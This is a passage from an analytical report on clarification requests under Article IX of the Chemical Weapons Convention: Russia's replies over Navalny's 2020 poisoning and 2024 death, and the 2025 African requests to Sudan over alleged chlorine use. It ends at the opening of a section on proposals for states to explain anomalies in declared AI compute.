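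The figures are also less impressive than they look. The police had announced the 100 seized items and more than 20 forensic studies on 27 August 2020, a week after the poisoning, so Russia had little to add on either after 13 months. Shulgin's examples of the people interviewed were Navalny's contacts, people who had attended his events and passengers on the plane. He did not mention the officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, who had been following Navalny. President Putin had reportedly confirmed the surveillance in December 2020, after the investigative website Bellingcat accused a team of FSB officers of the poisoning, which he denied. An investigation that set out to explain the OPCW's result would have had to question those officers.

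The form of Russia's reply was also a problem, because Russia had a duty to explain but largely left other governments to look for its answer in 231 pages of enclosures.

Western governments did not fully meet the same standard. Most of Russia's questions fell outside paragraph 2, because they concerned a police inquiry or Pevchikh's movements and raised no doubt about anyone's compliance. Germany did not need to tell Russia about the visit to Berlin either. Russia had better grounds to ask about the formula. Germany knew of a nerve agent that was on no Schedule, and Shulgin could reasonably ask why nobody had proposed adding it, as members had done after Salisbury. According to Russia, Germany first said the formula was secret because it would reveal what the German army knew about chemical weapons, and later cited Navalny's refusal to share his data. Both reasons are plausible, but Germany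 would have done better to give them in its answer of 18 October than to refer Russia to a report without the formula.

### Counter-questions as a tactic

Russia responded with questions of its own, as it had after Salisbury. Russia's questions do not prove bad faith, because a government that did not know how its citizen was poisoned would also want the formula and the bottle.

Russia made its own answer depend on those of other states. It argued that Russian law did not allow a criminal case without evidence of a crime, that the evidence was in Berlin, and that the inquiry could not go further until Germany sent it. But paragraph 2 of Article IX contains no such condition. Russia also had evidence of its own, such as the Omsk samples and the clothes police had taken from the hospital.

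Russia's tactic of asking its own questions worked well in other ways. Governments that had taken no side saw two sets of unanswered questions and two accusations of breaking Article IX, and would have had to read hundreds of pages to compare them. The argument moved from the nerve agent to a water bottle and a passenger list. The bottle gave Russia a real weakness to exploit, because Navalny's own colleagues had collected it and taken it to Berlin, and the OPCW had never tested it. Since Russia had sent questions to only four of the 45 states, it could treat a collective request as a quarrel with a few Western governments.

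Demanding answers had a disadvantage for Russia, because in doing so it accepted in writing that the deadline and the standard of sufficiency are binding. It had called the French and Swedish silence "a direct violation" of the convention, and other governments can say the same of any request that Russia leaves unanswered.

### Why the 45 states stopped there

Russia's ten days to answer ended on 15 October 2021. From the next day Britain could have made a Council request and, if that failed, sought a group of experts and special sessions. Under Article IX the group of experts comes only after a Council request, though Quinn suggests the states could call for it straight away. The states did none of this and gave no detailed public explanation.

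A request through the Council would have added little, because it would have sent Russia the same questions with another ten days to answer, and Russia had just shown how it would respond. A group of experts could not have visited Russia, and would have had to rely mainly on what the five laboratories had already published and whatever Russia chose to add. Setting up the group also required 28 votes. The Council had found enough votes to make demands of Syria in July 2020, but Russia is a permanent member of the UN Security Council and a much more useful ally. Only 15 members had voted against Russia's proposal for a joint investigation in 2018. If a vote on a group of experts had failed, Russia could have claimed that the Council did not share the Western doubts.

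Timing was also a reason not to seek a special session. Sixty days from 16 October would have ended on 15 December, and the Conference's regular session opened before then, on 29 November. Any government could raise the case there without collecting 65 supporters, and 55 states did so jointly.

A challenge inspection was possible from the start. Inspectors could have gone to the hotel in Tomsk, though the police had searched Navalny's room more than a year earlier, or to the institutes that Bellingcat had linked to the poisoners. Meier and Kelle acknowledged that much was known about the Russian programme but doubted that an inspection would expose it. A dose small enough to smear on clothing leaves little for inspectors to find in a working laboratory. The case therefore supports the view that governments held back because they feared an inconclusive inspection. Fear of exposing intelligence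 sources explains less, since the evidence of the poisoning was already public.

Meier and Kelle also feared that Russia might leave the convention. When the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, Dmitry Polyansky, asked why Syria should keep cooperating with the OPCW at all. If Russia had left, the OPCW would have lost its access to the Russian chemical industry, where it still carried out inspections. Western governments could impose sanctions on Russia without a vote at the OPCW, and did. By the time the Council next met, in March 2022, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and a second round of questions about the poisoning was no longer a priority.

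### A record or an empty procedure

Supporters of the request can point to the written record it produced. In 2018 Russia had complained that nobody had asked it properly, and it could not make that complaint again. Its official account of its investigation was now in circulation, and others could check it against Navalny's treatment in Omsk and the Kremlin's earlier remarks. The Council of Europe's committee relied on the unanswered questions when it urged Russia in January 2022 to give "substantive replies". Governments could also use the exchange when they questioned Russia again in 2026, over Navalny's death in prison.

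The opposing argument is that Russia answered badly and faced nothing worse than complaints at the Conference. Meier and Kelle, who had welcomed the request, concluded that Russia was "shielding itself with treaty-based clarification procedures" instead of using them to settle the dispute. On this view, the exchange did some harm by showing other governments that they can give a bad answer without consequences, and that a long one can pass for cooperation.

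About as many states signed joint statements criticising Russia after the exchange as before it, which suggests that Russia's answers did not win over states that had not already taken a side. At the Conference, 58 states criticised Russia together in late 2020, before the questions, according to a Russian statement in the OPCW's records (2021), and 55 did so in November 2021, after them. In the Council, the number was 44 in March 2021 and 45 in October. Some governments may have changed their minds without signing a statement.

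Different questions might have achieved more. Russia could answer "what steps have you taken?" with a list of police interviews. Questions about what remained of the Soviet Novichok programme, where the work had taken place and what had happened to the stocks would have been harder to answer, because other governments could have compared the reply with Russia's declarations. These questions would have been more confrontational, and Russia would probably have evaded them too. But it would have been evading questions about the central ban on chemical weapons, and the 45 states could have taken a much clearer complaint to the Council.

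## The 2025 requests to Sudan through the Executive Council

In June 2025 three African states sent requests to Sudan through the Executive Council about the alleged use of chemical weapons in the country's civil war. The United States had made the allegation but did not make a request itself. The 45 states that questioned Russia in 2021 never took their questions to the Council.

### The American accusation

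Since April 2023 the Sudanese army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). The army's commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, also heads the Sovereignty Council, which governs the country. On 22 May 2025 the US State Department announced that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024. According to Scoop's *Imposing Measures On Sudan For Its Use Of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the department made this determination under a 1991 US law. It also told Congress that Sudan was violating the convention. In June the United States restricted exports to Sudan and Sudan's access to US government credit.

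The United States never published its evidence. *Secret dossier adds to evidence of chemical weapons in Sudan* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by Khaleej Times, reports that some of it came from a Middle Eastern intelligence service. The service had compiled nearly 150 documents, images and recordings about a secretive army unit that allegedly made chlorine munitions. American officials used some of the images in January 2025 to assess whether Sudan had chemical weapons. The file suggests that some of the chlorine came from a civilian water treatment plant.

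Sudan denied the charge the next day. Its foreign ministry complained that the United States had avoided raising the matter at the OPCW, although both countries were members and Sudan had a seat on the Council. The ministry called notifying the OPCW "the essential first step" (Mohamed (2025), *Letter dated 24 May 2025 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan*). Russia had made a similar complaint about Britain in 2018. Article IX did not oblige either the United States or Britain to ask for clarification first.

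On 29 May Burhan set up a national committee to investigate and report "without delay". Its members came from the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and the General Intelligence Service. In the announcement (Mohamed (2025), *Letter dated 29 May 2025 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan*), the government also declared its "disbelief" in the accusations.

### What Mauritania asked for

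Mauritania wrote to the Council's chairperson, Thomas Schieb of Germany, on 4 June. Chad followed on 11 June and Benin on 16 June. Guinea-Bissau sent notes supporting the requests but did not make its own, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025).

In its note verbale, Mauritania cites only paragraph 4 of Article IX, under which the Council obtains clarification from another state. But Mauritania first asks the Council to consider "reports and assessments issued by third States Parties" at its next session, "in order to help clarify the situation". This opening request does not call for an answer from Sudan, and is closer to paragraph 3, under which the Council shares information it already has.

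The second half of the note asks three questions:

1. Have chemical weapons been used or deployed in the conflict?
2. How will the national committee conduct a fair and prompt investigation, given the foreign ministry's disbelief, and will independent investigators take part?
3. Does Sudan possess chemical weapons, or know of any on its territory?

The note does not specify who should answer. But only Sudan could answer the second question, and it was the obvious state to answer the third, so this half is a paragraph 4 request in substance. The first question is neutral, since it does not name the army and an honest answer would also have to cover the RSF.

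The Council treated the whole note as a paragraph 4 request, which was sensible because paragraph 3 would have yielded very little. The answer would have been roughly what the Director-General, Fernando Arias, reported on 8 July, that the Secretariat had not received "any sufficiently substantiated elements" about the allegations (the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General* (2025) to the July session). The Council's July conclusions do not mention the reports from other states that Mauritania wanted it to consider.

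These may have been the first requests made through the Council. The 2003 review conference noted that there had been none since 1997, but the 22 years from 2003 to 2025 remain uncertain. The Council's reports do not describe the three requests as the first, though their passages on Sudan mention no earlier one. Mauritania's request was the earliest of the three and came nine months before the Council request to Russia over Navalny's death.

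### Sudan's answers and the ten-day limit

The Council forwarded all three requests to Sudan, as recorded in a document dated 17 June. On 23 June the chairperson sent every State Party Sudan's separate answers, a wider distribution than paragraph 4 requires.

| Request | Date of the note | Days until 17 June | Days until 23 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritania | 4 June | 13 | 19 |
| Chad | 11 June | 6 | 12 |
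| Benin | 16 June | 1 | 7 |

The treaty allows 12 days for the whole exchange. Chad's and Benin's requests met that limit, but Mauritania's took 19 days from the date on the note.

Sudan probably did not cause the delay. If it received the request on 17 June, it answered within six days, and France's *Contrer la menace que pose l’emploi d’armes chimiques* (2025) confirms that Sudan replied within the time limit. The delay more likely arose before 17 June. According to its postscript, Mauritania's note replaced an earlier one with the same number, so the Council may have received the final version some days after 4 June. If it did not, the Council missed its 24-hour limit for forwarding a request.

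The Council's public report does not describe Sudan's answers, which delegations could read on Catalyst, the OPCW's online platform for member states. Sudan publicly denied using chemical weapons and said its committee would investigate. These statements would answer Mauritania's first question and perhaps its third, but little of the second.

### What the Council recorded

In July 2025 the Council "noted" the three requests and Sudan's clarifications, and "decided to remain seized of the matter". By noting the clarifications, the Council acknowledged receiving them but did not judge whether they were sufficient, so Sudan could not claim that it had been cleared.

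The decision to "remain seized of the matter" kept the case open. Any delegation could raise it again without submitting a new request, and the next report would probably mention it. The decision gave Sudan no new deadline and the Secretariat no new task.

| Session | New documents on Sudan | Speakers besides Sudan | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Three requests, Guinea-Bissau's notes and Sudan's answers | The three requesting states and nine others | Noted the requests and answers; decided to remain seized |
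| October 2025 | Two notes from Chad, dated 14 and 23 July | The United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia | Decided to remain seized |
| March 2026 | None listed | The United States and France | Recalled its earlier decisions |

The October entry comes from the OPCW's *Report of the 110th Session of the Executive Council* (2025). Chad wrote its first note three days after the July session ended, so it evidently still wanted to pursue the matter, but the report records no further answer from Sudan. None of the three requesting states spoke on Sudan in October or March. In March the Council did not repeat its decision to "remain seized" of the Sudan case, and the phrase appears in the OPCW's report on that session only after the passage about the new request to Russia.

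The Council also "remains seized" of the chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China, but in that case it has a destruction plan and regular inspections. It made Syria's weapons programme a permanent item on its agenda, whereas it discussed Sudan under the general heading of threats from chemical weapons use.

The states that had requested clarification could have asked for further clarification or a group of experts. From early August 2025, 60 days after its request, Mauritania could also have sought a special session of the Conference. The Council's reports up to March 2026 mention none of these steps. A group of experts would have had little to examine, since the Secretariat had no substantiated information.

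### Why other African states asked and Washington did not

Chad borders Sudan, but Mauritania, Benin and Guinea-Bissau are in West Africa, more than a thousand kilometres away. In its note, Mauritania gives regional security as its reason and warns that terrorist groups could obtain the weapons and that nobody on the ground could deal with a chemical incident.

At the October session, Sudan's delegation accused the United Arab Emirates of arming the RSF through Chad and Libya, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan continues engagement with Washington over chemical weapons claims* (2025). It did not explicitly connect the accusation to these requests. If the accusation is true, Chad had an interest in embarrassing the Sudanese army, but that does not explain why Mauritania and Benin also wrote. A hostile state can still make a proper request, and Article IX requires the same answer whatever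 the motive.

The United States had less to gain from a request. It had already reached its conclusion and imposed sanctions, and it was talking to Sudan directly. A request would also have led Sudan to ask for the evidence, which Sudan did anyway in July. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan asks U.S. for evidence on chemical weapons claim* (2025) reports that the Sudanese delegation told the Council it needed access to the underlying information for any allegation to be handled objectively. Washington could hardly give the Sudanese army the messages that another agency had intercepted from it.

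Mauritania did not have this problem. A Council request needs only a doubt, so Mauritania could cite the American finding without any evidence of its own. The case therefore supports the view that governments avoid formal requests partly to protect their sources. It also shows a way around the difficulty, since one government can accuse in public and others can make the formal request. No public evidence shows that Washington arranged this.

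The states that requested clarification could not judge Sudan's answer because they did not know what the United States knew. The United States could judge it but had not made the request, so it would have had to file its own before it could use paragraph 4 to demand a better answer.

### The talks with Washington and the national committee

In July 2025 Sudan said that the United States was willing to share data through technical channels, and that its committee would investigate as soon as it received them. Russia had similarly made its inquiry into Navalny's poisoning wait for Western evidence. Sudan's position was somewhat more reasonable, because the allegations concerned a whole war rather than a single poisoning. But the committee included the defence ministry, which could have begun by checking the army's own flight logs and chlorine stocks.

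Other governments initially encouraged the talks. Britain welcomed them in October (Rampling, *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). On 9 October, while the Council was still meeting, the broadcaster France 24 published images of yellow-green plumes and of chlorine canisters adapted for dropping from the air. Mohanasakthivel (2025), an analyst at an Indian defence institute, writes in *Chemical Weapons in Sudan's Civil War* that the images strongly suggested the army had used chlorine around Khartoum.

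At the Conference in November 2025 the United States demanded that Sudan acknowledge its violations and dismantle its programme under OPCW verification. It recognised the efforts of Sudan's national committee but added that "stated commitments are not sufficient" (the United States' *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). In March 2026 the United States urged Sudan to declare any production facilities and munitions, and warned that it would "revisit our approach to Sudan's seat" on the Council (the United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026)). In July 2025 France had hoped the committee would remove all doubt. In *Contrer la menace que pose l’emploi d’armes chimiques* (2026) it called the chlorine allegations credible and was still waiting for the committee's conclusions.

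The direct talks had failed by June 2026, when Washington announced a second round of sanctions. Sudan's UN ambassador told the Security Council that an American technical team had visited areas of alleged use and taken soil samples from four of them, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan denies rejecting U.S. truce proposal at UN Security Council* (2026). He said the United States had still shown no proof. If the visit went as he described, it gave American experts more access than a group of experts under paragraph 4 would have had. But the OPCW did not collect the samples, so any result would be open to the same doubts as other national findings.

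In July the State Department objected that the committee could not replace an OPCW investigation (allAfrica's *Sudan Rejects U.S. Remarks On Chemical Weapons Allegations*). Sudan replied that it had never claimed otherwise and was ready to cooperate with the OPCW (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026)). But it refused to admit the UN's human rights fact-finding mission, arguing in part that its national commission was sufficient. The mission's chairman called such arguments "weak" (The National's *UN's Sudan fact-finding mission blasts SAF-aligned government's 'weak' argument for denying access* (2026)). The mission has no role under the convention, so the two positions do not strictly conflict, but the refusal makes Sudan's offer to the OPCW less convincing.

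There was also reason to doubt the committee, because Burhan had appointed it and the New York Times reported that messages in the dossier suggested he had direct knowledge of the alleged programme.

### The Conference of November 2026

In September, before the Conference met again, former OPCW officials issued a 32-page report based on interviews with eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. Two described a military aircraft over the Al-Jaili refinery north of Khartoum in September 2024, barrel-like objects, strange odours and about 20 workers with breathing trouble. The report found the testimony credible but did not identify a chemical or conclude that anyone had used one as a weapon, according to The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026). The headline of Harding (2026), *Former investigators have 'every reason to believe' chemical weapons were used*, makes a stronger claim. Experts who reviewed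 images from the dossier for the New York Times thought a chemical weapons effort plausible, but cautioned that only impartial investigators in Sudan could confirm it.

The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference on 24 November that it was "disappointing" that nobody had given the Secretariat detailed information. She had met Sudanese representatives and offered technical help with their investigation, and she hoped Sudan would circulate its findings to the members. She also asked states with evidence to share it, in confidence if necessary (allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026)). Arias had reported a similar lack of information 16 months earlier. The criticism applies to the accusers as well as to Sudan, because the OPCW's confidentiality rules would have let the United States submit at least part of its case without publishing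 it.

Britain called on Sudan to complete a credible investigation and share the findings "transparently and in full". Sudan's delegation replied only that the committee "had initiated the necessary measures" to verify the allegations, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026), a report from Sudan's state news agency. Burhan had told the committee 18 months earlier to report without delay, but it had published no findings, and Mauritania's questions about its timetable and independence still had no public answer.

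On the same day, the Conference elected Africa's Council members for the term beginning in May 2027. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that Angola, Cameroon and Morocco kept their seats, while Tanzania and Tunisia replaced Sudan and Rwanda. The reports do not show why Sudan lost its seat or whether this was a penalty connected to the American warning in March, and Rwanda lost its seat too. Sudan remains on the Council until May 2027 and can vote until then on any proposal to examine its own answers.

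## The 2026 request to Russia over Navalny's death

Navalny survived the poisoning of 2020 and returned to Russia, where the authorities imprisoned him. On 16 February 2024 he died in a penal colony at Kharp, in the Arctic region of Yamalo-Nenets. The authorities said he had felt ill after a walk and lost consciousness, and that an ambulance crew could not revive him. On 14 February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a nerve toxin found in a South American frog. Nineteen days later they sent Russia questions through the Executive Council, a step never taken by the 45 states that questioned Russia in 2021.

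### The accusation

Navalny's supporters obtained samples from his body in February 2024 and smuggled them abroad, according to Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service (2026). His widow, Yulia Navalnaya, later said that two laboratories had concluded that he had been poisoned. Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026) reports that laboratories in five countries had identified the substance as epibatidine by February 2026. The five governments accused Russia of breaching the Chemical Weapons Convention and wrote to the Director-General, Fernando Arias, the same day.

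The governments treated the presence of epibatidine in the samples as established. They inferred that it caused Navalny's death, which *Statement of the European Union* (Attas, 2026) and later British speeches called highly likely. The case against the Russian state is mainly circumstantial. In March Rampling quoted the British Foreign Secretary as saying that only Russia had "the means, motivation and opportunity" to use the toxin. That is a strong argument about a prisoner in a remote colony, but it holds only if the toxin was already in his body when he died.

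Natural exposure is very unlikely. The Czech Republic (2026) pointed out that epibatidine is not known to occur naturally in Russia. The frog stops producing the toxin once it is taken from its habitat, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). But chemists have been able to make epibatidine since the 1990s. They hoped to develop a painkiller from it but gave up because the margin between a useful dose and a dangerous one was too small. Arias told the Council that it is more toxic than the nerve agent VX.

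### The exchange by date

| Date in 2026 | Days after the request | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | – | The five governments publish their conclusion and write to the Director-General |
| 16 February | – | Russia rejects the accusation in a note for circulation to all members |
| 2 March | – | The Director-General tells the five that the convention covers epibatidine |
| 5 March | 0 | The five submit a Council request, and the Council forwards it to Russia |
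| 13 March | 8 | Russia replies |
| 18 March | 13 | Russia writes to the Secretariat |
| 30 March | 25 | The Secretariat answers |
| 6 April | 32 | Russia writes to the Secretariat again |
| 4 May | 60 | France sends the Council a further note |

The first round met every deadline in paragraph 4. The Council forwarded the request the same day, and Russia replied in eight days, within the ten-day limit. Sudan had taken 19 days to answer Mauritania the year before.

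The timing was less satisfactory, because the Council met from 10 to 13 March and Russia's answer arrived on the last day, after delegations had debated the request. The OPCW report on the session records the request and the speakers but not the answer. The Council decided only to "remain seized of the matter", whereas in 2025 it had noted Sudan's answers.

France spoke for the five governments and Russia replied. Nine delegations then made statements of their own: the United States, Germany, Britain, China, the Czech Republic, New Zealand, Iran, Sweden and the Netherlands. African and Latin American states held 17 of the 41 seats, but none spoke on the case.

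Russia also corresponded with the Secretariat. The cover pages of the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. NV/ODG-809/26* (2026), the Russian Federation's *Request for Circulation of a Document at the 112th Session* (2026) and a second Russian request with the same title give the dates of these notes but not their subject. Russia had at least two matters open with the Secretariat at the time, Arias's position on epibatidine and Russia's own July 2025 request for a technical assistance visit over alleged Ukrainian use of toxic chemicals. Russia was still pressing that request in March, according to TASS's *Kiev's use of chemicals, West's anti-Russian campaign*. Neither matter would have affected the deadlines in paragraph 4, which bind the accused state and the Council.

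### Questions about a second programme

In Korczynski (2026), *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, Germany's deputy representative explained the request by saying that the second poisoning showed that Russia had developed "a second, undeclared chemical weapons programme" in addition to Novichok. Rampling demanded a comprehensive reply to the questions, which neither speaker listed. The concern was clearly more serious than in 2021, when the 45 states asked mainly about the Russian police investigation, because developing an undeclared weapon would breach the central ban in Article I.

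The samples alone do not establish a "programme", because the dose for one man is tiny and a single skilled chemist might be able to make it. But Article I bans the development or use of any chemical weapon in any quantity, so the five states did not need to prove that a programme existed.

There is some public evidence of Russian research on epibatidine. The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet, reported that in 2013 staff of GosNIIOKhT, a state institute that earlier investigations had linked to Novichok, published a method of making the toxin. According to Radio Liberty's Russian service (2026), a second article covered the toxin's effects, how to administer it and how to detect it in the body. Journalists also found a 2015 paper on related compounds, and six of its seven authors worked at a research centre called Signal. An unnamed Russian chemist told The Insider that he thought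 Signal had made the poison.

Published papers show that Russian state institutes knew how to make epibatidine and how to find it in a body. They are weak evidence of a secret weapon, since chemists in other countries had studied the same molecule as a painkiller. But other governments could use them under Article IX to ask Russia how much epibatidine each institute had made, for what purpose, and what had happened to it. Under the general purpose criterion, the quantity has to fit the purpose, so those governments could judge whether Russia's explanation was consistent.

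Britain and the European Union used this evidence to impose sanctions, which did not need a vote at the OPCW. On 3 July the EU sanctioned six Russians, including four researchers at Signal and a chemist at GosNIIOKhT. Three days later Britain sanctioned seven other people, as well as Signal and a military medical institute. In October the EU extended its sanctions framework for chemical weapons to 2031, according to The Brussels Times' *EU extends sanctions targeting chemical weapons as critical framework set to 2031*.

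### How Russia answered

Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* reports that in February, before the formal reply, Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, told TASS that Russia rejected the "absurd insinuations" but was always ready for an expert discussion based on facts. After the formal reply, Tarabrin (2026) used his right of reply at the March session to complain that his opponents had not produced one serious fact. He added that they would have learned more at the briefing on the Salisbury and Amesbury poisonings that his delegation had held the day before.

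In July some delegations were accusing Russia of refusing to answer. Tarabrin told the Council that this was untrue, in remarks published by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). He said Russia had given all its clarifications on time and in the same style as its opponents' questions. He thought professional dialogue was practically impossible with delegations that wanted an admission of guilt and offered no evidence.

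He had a point about the admission of guilt. The five states announced their verdict on 14 February and asked their questions on 5 March, so Russia could reasonably doubt that any answer would change their minds. Britain had been open to the same complaint in 2018. But paragraph 4 requires a state to provide clarification even if it thinks the questions are hostile, and the tone of the questions does not excuse a polemical answer.

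Speed was therefore not the problem. To clear up this doubt, Russia would have had to provide the autopsy findings, any toxicology results, Navalny's medical records and a list of the people who had access to him. In the remarks that TASS and RIA Novosti reported, Tarabrin offered none of this. He argued that the OPCW had no authority over toxins, that someone might have tampered with the samples, and that the West wanted to distract from other matters. Even if all three arguments were correct, they would not explain how Navalny, who was 47, died after a walk.

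### Whether the convention covers a frog toxin

Tarabrin did not accept that the OPCW could discuss epibatidine. Meduza reported that, in his view, toxins belong under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. That treaty does ban toxin weapons, so the question is whether the Chemical Weapons Convention covers them too.

Arias answered in a letter to the five on 2 March and again in the Council on 10 March. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals whatever their origin or method of production. It therefore covers epibatidine made in a laboratory as well as epibatidine from a frog, which is a biotoxin (a poison produced by a living thing). Using either to kill someone through its toxic effect counts as using a chemical weapon. Arias also pointed out that Schedule 1 lists two biotoxins, ricin and saxitoxin. He accepted that states could also deal with the case under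 the Biological Weapons Convention.

The text of the Chemical Weapons Convention strongly supports Arias. If toxins belonged only to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the negotiators would have had no reason to put ricin and saxitoxin on Schedule 1. Article XIII also preserves members' obligations under the 1972 treaty, which makes most sense if the two treaties overlap. The five governments take the same view, according to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*.

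Russia had a practical reason to prefer the other reading, because complaints under the 1972 treaty go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

Arias's opinion did not bind the members, and he said such matters were for them and the Council to address. The five did not need a ruling anyway, because the Council has to forward any request under paragraph 4. The dispute's only effect was to let Russia reply with an objection about scope instead of an explanation.

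### Where the samples came from

At the March session, Tarabrin suggested that someone could have added synthetic epibatidine to the samples during their long stay in a Western country, to accuse Russia. He also complained that the five governments "forgot to explain" how they had obtained the samples and how the samples had reached the laboratories, according to TASS's *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results*.

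The complaint about the samples' history is fair. In 2020 the OPCW followed Navalny's samples from the hospital in Berlin to the laboratory. In 2024 nobody from the OPCW saw the samples being taken, and private individuals carried them out of Russia. Agreement between several laboratories makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but it can't show what happened to the samples before they arrived. The five may have kept quiet about the route to protect people still in Russia, but they could have described it to the Secretariat in confidence.

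Chemical analysis may not settle the question either. Laboratory studies suggest that the human body hardly breaks down epibatidine, according to The Insider. If so, analysts may find few breakdown products to show that the toxin passed through a living person. Its distribution across tissues could still be informative, depending on which tissues the supporters obtained.

The tampering theory is poorly supported, however. Tarabrin described an opportunity and a motive for tampering but gave no evidence that it happened. The theory also fits badly with his argument about scope, because a compound synthesized in a laboratory is the version that least resembles a biological weapon.

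Russia was also in the best position to test the theory. Its authorities had the body first, and its pathologists may have kept samples. If independent laboratories found no epibatidine in those samples, that would seriously weaken the European finding. Russia had passed up a similar chance in 2020, when Arias offered to send samples from Russia directly to designated laboratories.

The five could have asked the OPCW to repeat their analysis. An OPCW result would have addressed the charge that their laboratories were biased, but not the doubts about how the samples were transported. The organisation may not have been well equipped for the task. In October Britain supported a draft decision to set up a network of laboratories for analysing biotoxins, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

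### The French note and the steps after it

France wrote to the Council again on 4 May, the 60th day after the request. It probably chose the date deliberately, because paragraph 7 allows a state to ask for a special session of the Conference after 60 days without a solution. According to the cover page of the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026), the note refers to the joint request and to Russia's reply. The cover page does not show whether France asked for anything.

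France may have wanted to record that the doubt remained. It may also have asked for further clarification under paragraph 4(d). Tarabrin's remark in July that Russia gave "all" clarifications on time could refer equally to a second round or to the answers of 2021 and March 2026. The OPCW's cover page mentions only circulation to Council members, whereas in March a separate document recorded that the Council had forwarded the request to Russia. That makes a second question to Russia somewhat less likely.

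There is no sign that the five went on to seek a group of experts under paragraph 4(e), a special session of the Council under 4(f) or a special session of the Conference. Britain repeated the accusation about epibatidine in its October and November statements but did not mention Article IX when discussing Russia. The November statement called for an OPCW investigation to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine, but not for one into Navalny's death.

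One possible reason the five did not propose a group of experts is that they could have lost the vote. In March 2026 the Western and Eastern European groups held 15 of the 41 seats. If Japan and South Korea had joined them, the proposal would have had 17 votes and needed another 11 from the remaining 24 members, who included China, Iran and Sudan. The experts could not have visited the colony, so the five would have risked defeat for a report based largely on documents they already had.

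A special session of the Conference needed 65 supporters. The European Union made its statement in March on behalf of its 27 members and 11 other countries, 38 in all. Adding the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea gives 45. The largest joint statement against Russia after the first poisoning had 58 signatories. To reach 65, the five would have had to persuade governments that had stayed out of the dispute for six years.

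In 2021 there was another reason to wait, because the regular Conference opened before the 60 days were over. In 2026 it opened on 23 November, more than six months after the French note. But the Council's regular session in July gave the five an earlier chance to raise the case and made a special session of the Council less useful.

The five also apparently did not request a challenge inspection. Inspectors could have gone to the colony or to one of the two institutes, but two years had passed and a lethal dose leaves little to find. The five more likely feared an inconclusive result than the exposure of intelligence, since the laboratory finding was already public. However, according to a second RIA Novosti report, Tarabrin complained in July that the accusations rested on classified data.

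### A Council without Russia

Russia lost its Council seat in 2023, when it received 65 votes, one short of the 66 it needed, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW executive council election not above board*. It has lost every election since. In November 2025 members elected Ukraine, Slovakia and Slovenia to the Eastern European seats (Krychkovska, 2025, *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*), and Russia received 51 votes. A year later it received 46, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*.

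Russia had no vote, but it could still defend itself. It attended the March session as an observer, made a statement and used its right of reply. If the five had obtained a special session of the Council, paragraph 4 would have entitled Russia to take part in that too.

Three of Russia's accusers, Britain, France and Germany, were members of the Executive Council in March 2026, while Sweden and the Netherlands attended as observers. The chairperson who forwarded the request, Thomas Schieb, was Germany's ambassador. These positions mattered little in the first round, because the chairperson has no discretion over forwarding a request. They would matter more if the Council voted on whether Russia's answer was adequate.

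Paragraph 4 lets both sides vote, but only if they hold seats on the Council, so Sudan could vote on its own case while Russia could not. The rule for challenge inspections is fairer because it excludes both sides. Under that rule, the Western and Eastern European groups would have had 12 votes instead of 15, and the five would have found it even harder to reach 28.

Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reported Russia's complaint that states with a single military and political interest hold more than a third of the Council's seats. The two European and Western groups together do hold about that share. But adopting a decision takes two thirds of the Council, so a third can only block one. The accusers could not have condemned Russia without a dozen or so votes from Africa, Asia and Latin America.

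Tarabrin also claimed in November that members were being prevented from choosing the Council freely. The results suggest a simpler explanation, that fewer governments vote for Russia each time. Russia's absence from the Council still harms the procedure, because Russia can present any unfavourable decision as the work of its opponents, and governments that prefer to stay neutral may find that persuasive. When the Council made its demands of Syria in 2020, it could rely on a finding by the OPCW's own investigators, whereas in Navalny's case every finding came from governments that had already accused Russia.

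## Proposals to make states explain anomalies in declared AI compute

No treaty requires states to declare their AI compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that companies and governments use to train and run AI systems. Researchers have proposed several agreements that would. In these proposals, they write a lot about how to detect an anomaly (a mismatch between a declaration and other evidence), but much less about how a state would explain one.

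### What states would declare

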